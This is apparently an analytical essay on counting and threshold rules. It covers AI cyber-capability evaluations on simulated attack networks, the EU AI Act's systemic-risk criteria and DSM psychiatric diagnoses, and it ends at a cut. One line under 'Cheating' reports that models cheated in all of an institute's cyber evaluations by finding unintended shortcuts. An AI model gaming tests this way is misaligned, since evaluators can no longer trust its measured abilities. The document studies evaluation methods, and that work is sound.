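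After one model has crossed an alert threshold, better ones will usually cross it too, so further alerts are little help in judging how much more dangerous they are. The result then depends on how Google DeepMind assesses the critical level. Moving the threshold can be sensible, since a warning that every new model triggers is no longer useful. But outsiders would need to know the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change to tell whether the standard had been lowered. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement overall but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

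Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked" levels for significant risks below the critical level, but only for weapons and misalignment, not cybersecurity. A model that has passed the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level therefore has no tier of its own, and its safeguards depend on the response plan. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the critical cyber level in one section and safeguards against cyber misuse in another, which is useful because good safeguards could otherwise hide a rise in ability.

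### Isolated skills and longer attacks

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 self-contained challenges at least once but succeeded in only 59% of its attempts at full attack workflows, which also require planning and recovering from mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of its workflow attempts.

Most of the difference between 20 of 22 and 59% comes from the scoring, rather than from a gap between having skills and being able to combine them. Astra solved nine of the ten long tasks at least once, nearly the same proportion as 20 of 22. The "at least once" score is the better guide to what a patient attacker can achieve, and the average to the likely result of a single attempt.

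Difficulty labels can also mislead. On Irregular's challenges with real software and hardware, Sol solved 14% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63% and 39%. Challenges that human experts find easy are not always easy for a model, so counting solved challenges by difficulty may not show which skill the model lacks.

### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on whole attacks using "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that must be attacked in stages. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

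In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview's average was about 40% higher, but that figure doesn't reflect that it was the only one of the two to complete the whole attack.

The average of 22 steps covers three successful attempts and seven failed ones. The successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the failures averaged about 18. In a typical failure, the model got a little over halfway and did not take over the network.

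A model can be much closer to completing a whole attack than its average number of completed steps suggests. The next table shows a 32-step chain in which every step is equally hard, successes are independent, and the attempt ends at the first failure.

| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 97% | 20 | 38% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

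A model that averages 15 steps of a 32-step attack may be close to completing it regularly. If its success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, it goes from finishing about one attack in five to nearly three in four. Real steps are not equally hard, which can make the change even more abrupt. If no model can get past one step, completions can stay at zero for months until a new model does.

Counting steps is still useful as a warning. Before April, every model had a completion rate of zero on The Last Ones, but the average number of steps completed showed that some were getting further than others. A partial attack can also do harm, since the attacker may already have stolen something valuable, and a human accomplice could finish the attack.

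A test of a whole attack also can't measure how well a model handles the later steps if it fails early. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computing sections of "Cooling Tower", a cyber range about industrial control systems, so the AI Security Institute warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness in attacking industrial systems. Separate challenges would have tested that skill directly.

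A newer version of Mythos Preview soon got past the obstacle, finishing Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The Decoder gives the newer version's result on The Last Ones as six of ten, up from three. But ten attempts are few, and if the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead by luck nearly one time in five. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress, because no earlier model had finished that range.

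### From the first network to the hardest

The institute then built harder ranges. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

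| Model | Range | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
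| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while both newer models succeeded in every run that finished. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence of a high success rate despite the small sample, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that well only about 5% of the time. The evidence for GPT-6 Astra is a little weaker because its figure leaves out runs that did not finish.

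Once two models complete every attack, the completion rate can no longer separate them, but time and cost still can.

| Model | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At these prices, an attacker can afford many failures. Even at the five-step example's 7% success rate, a successful attack would cost about $2,600 on average if each attempt cost $168.

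According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

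How much the head start matters depends on which steps it let the model skip. In the five-step example, skipping one of the strong steps raises the chance of a complete attack from 6.6% to 7.3%, while skipping the weak step raises it to 66%. An evaluator should therefore say which step a model skipped, since "31 steps out of 32" could mean that it skipped an easy step or the only hard one.

The lack of defenders is probably the more important limitation. In April the AI Security Institute noted that its ranges did not penalise a model for actions that would set off security alerts, so a model could get full marks without avoiding detection. Zero Energy had stronger security, but the test still didn't include people responding to the attack.

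Other test conditions can distort the results in either direction:

- **Computing budget:** Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on The Last Ones. A model that fails within a budget might succeed with a larger one.
- **Cheating:** In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds an unintended shortcut may get credit for a skill it never used.

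Testing without safeguards is more realistic for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute found that leading downloadable models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned against using this gap to predict how soon downloadable models would match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

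These jumps make it harder to choose an early-warning threshold. The institute also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time for this length fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At the new rate, the length grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with just under threefold at the old one, and newer models have exceeded even the faster trend. An alert threshold that gave a developer a year's notice at the old rate would give about seven months at the new one. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds when progress outruns the safety buffer.

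### Putting numbers on each step

A risk model describes every step from an attacker's decision to the resulting damage, including those that a simulated network leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write detailed scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages and the likely impact. Companies can then look for bottlenecks where AI help would make a real difference.

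SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety policies, has tried to quantify such scenarios. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine cyber risk models, and its companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method. The models relate scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to factors such as an attack's chance of success. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies paid rewards for.

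The benchmarks do not give these probabilities directly, so SaferAI ran a Delphi study in which human experts estimated how a given score would change each factor. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. SaferAI also used AI models to simulate experts. The estimates include a measure of their uncertainty.

A simplified, invented example shows how such a model works. Suppose 200 criminal groups each attempt ten attacks a year, every success causes $1 million in damage, and the attack is the five-step chain from the start of this section. To estimate yearly damage, multiply the four quantities:

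groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

Without AI, this gives 200 × 10 × 0.066 × $1 million, or about $131 million. AI could change the result in different ways.

| Effect of AI | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 131 | $131 million |
| The four strong steps rise to 100% | 10% | 200 | $200 million |
| Each group attempts twice as many attacks | 6.6% | 262 | $262 million |
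| The weak step rises from 10% to 30% | 19.7% | 394 | $394 million |

An analyst can change one number at a time to see which ability drives the result. Here it is the ability to complete the weak step. A task count with a pass mark of 50% would be four out of five in every row of the table, even though yearly damage triples in the last row.

The effects also multiply, so if AI both doubles the number of attempts and raises the chance of success at the weak step to 30%, yearly damage rises to about $787 million, six times the original figure.

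SaferAI found that AI systematically improved the success of attacks, their speed and the range of targets they could reach, but how it did so differed between the nine risk models. This is an argument against using one list of cyber tasks with one value of k, since an ability that matters a lot in one kind of attack may matter little in another.

The main weakness is that the estimate depends on expert judgment. If one expert thinks AI would raise the weak step to 15% and another thinks 40%, the estimates of yearly damage are $197 million and $525 million. Errors also multiply, so if experts overestimate each of the four quantities by half, the final figure is about five times too high. A single damage figure can look more precise than a count of solved challenges even though it is much less certain.

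Simulated experts make it easy to repeat the exercise for every new model, but they cannot remove this uncertainty. A hundred simulated experts that run on the same AI model may all share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people with different experience. Benchmarks also become less useful once models solve nearly every challenge, because the score stops rising and the experts have to guess what further progress would do.

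This method at least suits cybersecurity better than weapons of mass destruction. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because there is little historical data. Cyberattacks happen every day, so experts can compare some of their estimates, such as the number of attacks and their cost, with records.

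Even a poor estimate of total damage can rank the priorities correctly. If there are 20 criminal groups rather than 200, every damage figure in the table falls by a factor of ten, but improving the weak step still makes the largest difference. The ranking is much less reliable when the experts disagree about how much AI would improve each step. If AI raised the weak step's success rate only to 15%, doubling the number of attempts would do more damage.

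Tests like Zero Energy can replace some of the experts' guesses. When a model completes 12 attacks out of 12, experts don't have to estimate its chance at each stage of an undefended network of that kind, and can concentrate on what the test leaves out, such as how often a security team would notice the attack in time. If defenders stopped nine attempts out of ten, a model that completes every simulated attack would succeed in 10% of real ones, and the defenders' performance would be the most important number to measure.

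## The EU AI Act: a list of criteria with no stated number

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also must separate ordinary AI models from potentially dangerous ones. It covers general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Some of these carry what the Act calls "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm on a scale that affects the EU's market or society as a whole. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce it, on top of the duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

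The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the current wording. A model carries systemic risk if it meets "any of the following conditions":

- it has "high impact capabilities", judged with appropriate technical tools;
- the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those, having regard to a list of criteria in Annex XIII.

At the top level, meeting either of two conditions is enough (k = 1, n = 2). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

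### Computation as a presumption

According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, high-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises whenever a better model appears. The definition does not specify which capabilities have to match, or how many, so a model that equals the best models at biology but trails them at everything else might or might not qualify.

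In practice, classification depends mostly on one number. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. At the speed assumed earlier for GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips, a training run would reach that number in about 28 hours, so a serious attempt at a frontier model will pass it easily. But the presumption adds another proxy, because it uses training compute to stand in for capabilities, which already stand in for risk.

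Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission when a model meets the high-impact condition. The provider can also contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, so showing that hardly anyone uses the model would presumably not be enough.

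### Seven criteria and one figure

Annex XIII applies to the Commission's own decisions. It has seven criteria, which fall into three groups.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters, or weights | Size |
| Quality or size of the training data | Mostly size |
| Computation used in training | Size |
| Types of input and output, such as text | Ability |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | Ability |
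| Impact on the EU market because of the model's reach | Reach |
| Number of registered end-users | Reach |

According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the Commission "shall take into account" these criteria, and Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment". The Commission must therefore consider all seven, but a model doesn't have to meet any particular number of them, so the rule has an n but no k. None of the criteria has a stated weight, and only one has a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

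A fixed k would work badly with this list, because the size criteria overlap. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (2025), use a common rule of thumb:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Since computation follows from the other two size criteria, parameters and data, almost any large model would meet a "three of seven" rule before anyone had tested what it could do. A popular chatbot that handles images and sound could also meet the rule through the two criteria for reach and the one for range of inputs.

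### Two models with the same label

Suppose the Commission designates two invented models, neither of which reaches 10²⁵ operations.

| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 6 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²³ |
| Ability | Equals the best models at biology and works alone for days | Far behind the best models |
| Business users in the EU | 300 | 60,000 |
| Registered end-users in the EU | 5,000 | 40 million |

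Model G is dangerous because one malicious customer might be enough. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons to worry about Model H. A widely used model can spread political bias, stereotypes or misinformation a little at a time, even if it isn't highly capable. If slanted answers change the mind of one user in 1,000, Model H changes 40,000 minds and Model G changes five.

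Röttger and colleagues think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly already happening through ordinary use. Finding and reducing these harms takes different methods. Attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour and protection against theft mainly suit Model G, while a written risk assessment suits both. Röttger and colleagues concluded from a late draft of the EU's Code of Practice that the duties were compatible with risks from reach, though the draft gave those risks little prominence.

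The final Code usefully exempts a model from the security commitments if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download. Model H would probably qualify, which is reasonable, since a thief could download something better for free. But "inferior" is hard to apply to uneven models. If a downloadable model were better than Model G at everything except biology, a provider that compared averages might decide that Model G was exempt, even though a thief would still want it for its biology.

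It is also debatable whether the Commission could designate Model H at all. The Act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of models, and Model H lacks such capabilities. But Article 51 also allows designation for an equivalent "impact", and under Recital 111 a significant market impact due to reach is enough. The reading that allows designation seems better, because otherwise the reach criteria could only support a case that already rested on capabilities.

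### Assessing the risks one at a time

The label itself does not record why a model received it. Much of the missing detail comes back in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Providers can follow the Code or find another way to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign it go through four steps:

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory, and Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, lists them as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Providers must also look for others, such as harm to democratic processes.
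2. **Analyse each risk.** The provider writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. **Set acceptance criteria for each risk.** These are normally measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached.
4. **Decide.** The provider may go ahead only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable with a safety margin.

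One unacceptable risk is therefore enough to stop a release, however good the other results are. The separate judgment on overall risk also matters, because a provider might accept each risk singly but not the total. If four independent risks each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 3.9%. OpenAI's separate categories have no check on overall risk for a model that falls just short in all of them.

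Before releasing a model, the provider sends a report with every relevant test result to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation and the conditions that would invalidate the case for release. An official who read the reports on Models G and H could easily tell the two models apart. The public might not be able to, because the full reports go to the AI Office.

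Providers still decide how much risk is acceptable. The research centre CSET points out that they must at least do so in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the standard just before a release. They can revise their frameworks later, but must record how and why.

The Code also requires tiers to be measurable but does not prescribe how to combine several tests into one tier. A company could define a tier for a single risk as "any three of these five tasks", and the count would hide the same information as before.

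The Code works less well for Model H. All four compulsory risks concern frontier abilities, so the provider will assess political bias only if it identifies bias as a systemic risk. If it does, it can use criteria other than capability tiers, which is useful here because lower capability does not make a model less biased.

### Proposals for measuring "high-impact capabilities"

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts in October 2025. They do not represent the Commission's position. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest replacing the computation proxy with a weighted average of benchmark scores. They ran principal component analysis on 33 models and four benchmarks, and took the weights from the main component:

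score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

After adjusting for how widely scores vary on each benchmark, the weights are almost equal, between 23% and 26%. A regulator would choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example, but thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 was a more realistic choice by July 2025.

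| Model | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | GPQA (hard science) | MATH (hardest level) | HumanEval (coding) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Biology specialist (invented) | 85% | 80% | 40% | 90% | 2.28 |

Mistral Large is better at mathematics than GPT-4o but just misses the threshold. It would have met the threshold if its GPQA score had been less than two percentage points higher. When Hobbhahn and colleagues added random errors of about 2.5 points to the scores, the overall ranking hardly changed, with the equivalent of about 9 of the 528 pairs of models swapping places. That is much less reassuring for a company whose model is close to the threshold, because errors of that size could change whether the model meets it.

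To save money, the proposal also sets minimum scores. Testing stops if a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, 40% on GPQA or 45% on MATH. In the sample, every model that reached GPT-4o's overall score also met these minimums. The invented specialist would fail because it scores only 40% in mathematics, even though its overall score is more than twice the threshold. The minimums make an averaging rule also require a passing score on each of these benchmarks, which in this case produces a missed alarm.

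A bad test setup can do the same. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this and call their example a proof of concept. They recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and reference models every six months.

Burden and colleagues address the label "general-purpose", not systemic risk. They test models in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. For most models, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ by less than 0.1 on a scale where GPT-4o scores 3.9 and o1 scores 5.3, so the choice of average matters little compared with the cut-off. They say that a cut-off of 4.0 fits what regulators would expect and cite GPT-4o as a model that should qualify, but its score of 3.9 falls just short.

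They also suggest an explicit k-of-n threshold of three of the four domains. Five of the 16 possible profiles meet it, and any two models that meet it share at least two domains. As in Marcus and Brundage's bet, a count suits a claim about breadth, and weakness in one domain shouldn't exempt a model.

Vanschoren would add safety benchmarks, which test for specific harmful behaviour. To limit costs, Vanschoren would generally exempt a model that is weak overall from the detailed tests, unless it raised concerns about manipulation or loss of control or was meant for a sensitive use. A mediocre model with one dangerous skill in biology could therefore be missed, even though Vanschoren wants to catch such models.

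### The case for discretion, and against it

EU legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If they had written a task count into it, leading models would by now routinely pass the tests being counted. Without a fixed count, the Commission can still weigh "autonomy" and "tools" using current tests. A published number would also give providers a reason to stop just short of it.

The Commission can also change the fixed parts of the rule. It can amend the computation figure and add benchmarks through delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation that is quicker than rewriting the Act. It had not changed the figure by 27 July 2026. The consolidated text of that date, which includes that month's amendments to the Act, still has 10²⁵ and marks no change to Article 51.

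A company below the computation figure cannot predict from Annex XIII whether the Commission will designate its model. A wrong guess has more serious consequences once the Commission can enforce the duties, which began on 2 August 2025. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models and ordering recalls.

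Financial regulators have met the same complaint about clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. When the European Commission (2020) drew up indicators for deciding which foreign clearing houses were systemically important, some firms objected that the wide range of indicators gave the EU's markets regulator too much flexibility. Firms told the Bank of England (2022) that its approach seemed subjective and asked for more certainty. For large banks, regulators moved closer to a formula. Mondaq's *OFR Identifies Common Measures to Determine Banks' Systemic Risk* describes a score that averages five categories, including size, complexity and cross-border activity. A bank can estimate its score in advance, but the total does not show whether size or complexity produced it.

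The Bank of England proposed to screen clearing houses with a few financial measures and then apply judgment to those that might matter. The AI Act already does something similar with computation and business users. It could extend this to end-users. Röttger and colleagues suggest a threshold in the millions, based on monthly figures from providers. The Commission could also state in each designation which criteria decided it. Companies would then have precedents to go by, and readers could tell whether a model was designated for its biological capabilities or its number of users.

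## Psychiatry and poverty measurement: what long use of counting rules has shown

The EU's AI Act lists criteria but does not state how many a model must meet. Psychiatrists have used minimum counts since 1980, when the third edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) began defining disorders by a list of symptoms and the number required for a diagnosis. Economists use similar rules to decide who is poor. People in both fields have argued at length about what such counts leave out.

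### Five of nine symptoms

The current edition, DSM-5, has nine symptoms for major depression, which Fried and Nesse (2015), in *Depression sum-scores don’t add up*, list as follows:

- depressed mood;
- loss of interest or pleasure;
- a change in appetite or weight;
- sleeping too little or too much;
- agitation or slowed movement;
- fatigue;
- feelings of worthlessness or guilt;
- trouble concentrating or deciding;
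- thoughts of death or suicide.

A patient needs at least five, including at least one of the first two. Without that condition, the number of qualifying combinations would be:

C(9,5) + C(9,6) + C(9,7) + C(9,8) + C(9,9) = 126 + 84 + 36 + 9 + 1 = 256

Some of these combinations include neither core symptom. There are 21 + 7 + 1 = 29 ways to choose five or more symptoms from the other seven, and subtracting them leaves 227 combinations.

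Requiring at least one of the two core symptoms therefore removes only 11% of the combinations. But it prevents a diagnosis based on poor sleep, poor appetite, fatigue, restlessness and poor concentration alone, a combination that a physical illness might also cause. Requiring both core symptoms would be much stricter, leaving 99 combinations.

Two patients can qualify for a diagnosis of major depression with only one listed symptom in common. One might have depressed mood, poor appetite, agitation, fatigue and insomnia, while the other has loss of interest, feelings of worthlessness, poor concentration, suicidal thoughts and a tendency to oversleep. They share only the sleep item, which the first patient meets by sleeping too little and the second by sleeping too much.

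Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) has a longer list of symptoms, divided into four clusters, and a patient must have a minimum number from each. In *636,120 Ways to Have Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*, Galatzer-Levy and Bryant (2013) calculated how many symptom combinations DSM-5 allows.

| Cluster | Symptoms listed | Symptoms needed | Qualifying combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliving the event | 5 | 1 | 31 |
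| Avoiding reminders | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Changes in thinking and mood | 7 | 2 | 120 |
| Arousal and reactivity | 6 | 2 | 57 |

Multiplying the last column gives 636,120 qualifying symptom profiles, up from 79,794 in the previous edition. Galatzer-Levy and Bryant argue that this eightfold increase made an already shapeless category worse. The increase came from DSM-5's three added symptoms, because three more yes-or-no items multiply the number of possible profiles by eight. The rule itself hardly became looser, since about 61% of possible profiles qualify under either edition.

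The cluster minimums also restrict the diagnosis more than the core pair does in depression. A rule of "any six of 20" would admit 1,026,876 combinations, and requiring a minimum from each cluster removes 38% of them. Two patients with PTSD may still have no symptom in common, but both relive the event in some way and avoid reminders of it.

### The combinations that real patients have

Depressed patients vary widely in the combinations of symptoms they actually have. In *Depression is not a consistent syndrome*, Fried and Nesse (2015) recorded each symptom as present or absent in 3,703 depressed outpatients who were starting treatment in STAR*D, a large American trial. They found 1,030 different symptom profiles, 501 of which belonged to a single patient each. The most common profile covered only 1.8% of the sample. They concluded that this variety casts doubt on whether depression is one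 specific condition.

The 1,030 profiles outnumber the 227 combinations because Fried and Nesse counted some opposite problems separately, such as insomnia and oversleeping. Lorenzo-Luaces, Buss and Fried (2021), in *Heterogeneity in major depression and its melancholic and atypical specifiers*, put the possible total in that study at 4,096 (2¹²), which includes combinations with fewer than five of the 12 symptoms. When they applied the DSM rule to questionnaire scores from the same trial, only 2,496 of 3,717 patients met it, so some of the 1,030 profiles may fall short of the rule. A study by Zimmerman and colleagues, which they also cite, gives a fairer comparison because it found 170 of the 227 combinations among 1,566 psychiatric outpatients.

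Counting profiles also ignores how common each one is. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* (Nunes, Trappenberg and Alda, 2020) illustrates this with an extreme case. If 99.999% of patients had one combination and the rest were spread over the other 226, the count would still be 227, although the patients would be almost identical.

Spiller, Duek and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Structure in Mental Disorder Presentations*, therefore looked at how often each combination occurs. National Elf Service's *The many faces of mental disorders* gives the share of people who had one of the ten most common:

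| Diagnosis | Share with one of the ten most common combinations |
|---|---|
| Depression | 55.4% |
| PTSD | 70.4% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 84.9% |
| Probable schizophrenia | 91.3% |

So ten combinations out of 636,120 cover most people with PTSD, which greatly weakens the argument based on the large number of possible combinations. The problem remains, however, because nearly half of the people with depression fall outside the ten most common combinations, and Spiller and colleagues warn that research findings may not apply well to people with rare ones. Most of the data came from American veterans' health records, and symptoms were assessed with questionnaires instead of full psychiatric interviews.

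How much variety researchers find also depends on how they define a symptom. Núñez, Delgadillo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding symptom profiles of depression with the PHQ-9 in a community sample*, studied 2,023 people in Chile who scored at least ten on a nine-item questionnaire. They counted a symptom as present if a person reported it at all. Eight profiles covered 55.6% of the sample, and a quarter of people had all nine symptoms.

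Nunes and colleagues recommend measures that take frequency into account. One of them is the number of equally common profiles that would produce the same variety:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + ... + pₙ²)

Here each p is the share of people with one profile. The published frequencies imply an effective number above 50 for Fried and Nesse's patients and at most about 13 for the Chilean sample. Both are far below the number of profiles found, 1,030 and 167 respectively.

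### What the diagnosis leaves out

A symptom count treats each symptom as an equally strong sign of severity. Fried and Nesse (2014), in *The Impact of Individual Depressive Symptoms on Impairment*, tested this by asking the STAR*D patients how much depression interfered with their work, home life and relationships. Sad mood accounted for 20.9% of the explained differences in impairment, and oversleeping for 0.7%. This is good evidence that two patients with five symptoms each can be impaired to very different degrees, although correlations between patients' own answers do not prove that sadness causes the impairment.

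The diagnosis also leaves out the cause. *Association of Different Adverse Life Events With Distinct Patterns of Depressive Symptoms* links different kinds of misfortune to different symptoms, but a diagnosis alone doesn't show which misfortune or which symptoms a patient had.

The loss matters most if it leads doctors to choose the wrong treatment, but the evidence for that is weaker. Fried and Nesse suggest that mixing different conditions under one name may help explain why researchers struggle to show that treatments work. But *Depression Subtypes in Predicting Antidepressant Response*, a report from another trial, concluded that the usual subtypes may be of minimal value in choosing an antidepressant. Researchers are now testing whether anti-inflammatory drugs help patients with particular symptoms and blood markers. Until such trials succeed, knowing a patient's full profile may help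 a doctor understand the patient better but not choose a better drug.

Clinicians using the DSM can add a "specifier", such as melancholic depression, meant to recover some of the lost detail. That label has its own counting rule, which requires one of two key features and at least three of six others. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found 646 symptom profiles among 1,053 melancholic patients and 891 among 1,443 others, or about 0.6 profiles per patient in both groups. The groups still did not differ significantly when the researchers ignored the extra melancholic symptoms. Adding a second count to the first had not produced a more uniform group.

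### Why psychiatrists still count

The 1980 edition of the DSM was meant to help different clinicians reach the same diagnosis. "The core idea was to increase diagnosis reliability," Spiller told Yale, in an article carried by the Association of American Universities. *The Network Structure of Symptoms* (Boschloo, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2015) criticizes the approach for ignoring the role of individual symptoms, but credits it with greatly improving reliability.

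The improvement is uneven. In the tests described in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, two clinicians assessed the same patient on separate occasions. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial on the results, lists PTSD among the reliable diagnoses but warns that a single interview may not give a reliable diagnosis of major depression. According to Psychiatric News (2012), the official report called clinicians' agreement on depression "questionable" but acceptable.

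PTSD has about 2,800 times as many qualifying combinations of symptoms as depression, yet clinicians agree on the diagnosis more often. The number of combinations is so a poor guide to how consistently people can apply a rule. David Kupfer, who led the DSM-5 task force, pointed out that symptoms of depression can fluctuate over several weeks. A cutoff magnifies the effect of these fluctuations, because a patient with exactly five symptoms loses the diagnosis when one of them fades.

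A count also gives a clear answer when doctors must decide whether to offer treatment or researchers must decide whom to enrol in a trial. Fried and Nesse, who criticise the practice, note that researchers routinely enrol people using a cutoff on a total score.

Critics of the DSM have proposed two main alternatives. Dimensional systems rate people on several continuous scales instead of classifying them as having a disorder or not. The best known is the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP. Network models represent how symptoms affect each other, such as insomnia causing fatigue. Boschloo and colleagues built one from 120 symptoms reported by 34,653 people.

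The case for an alternative is strongest where existing categories fail to separate people. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* compared the symptoms of 107,349 people. On average, symptoms differed by 40.5% between two people with the same disorder and by 41.8% between two people with different disorders. Among those with at least five clinically significant symptoms, 58.7% did not meet the criteria for any of the ten disorders in the study because they did not have the required combinations of symptoms.

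*Reconstructing Psychopathology* (2025) regrouped the DSM's symptoms by how they occur together and found that some disorders held up as coherent syndromes while others were notably varied. Psychiatry at the Margins' *DSM Disorders Disappear in Statistical Clustering of Psychiatric Symptoms* stresses the second result but adds that clinicians still diagnose hundreds of thousands of people with major depression every day. Fried (2026) argues in *JAMA Psychiatry* that no single classification can serve clinicians, researchers and policymakers equally well. That seems right, because a scale describes a patient more fully than a yes-or-no diagnosis, but a doctor using a scale still needs a cutoff to decide whom to treat.

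### Counting deprivations

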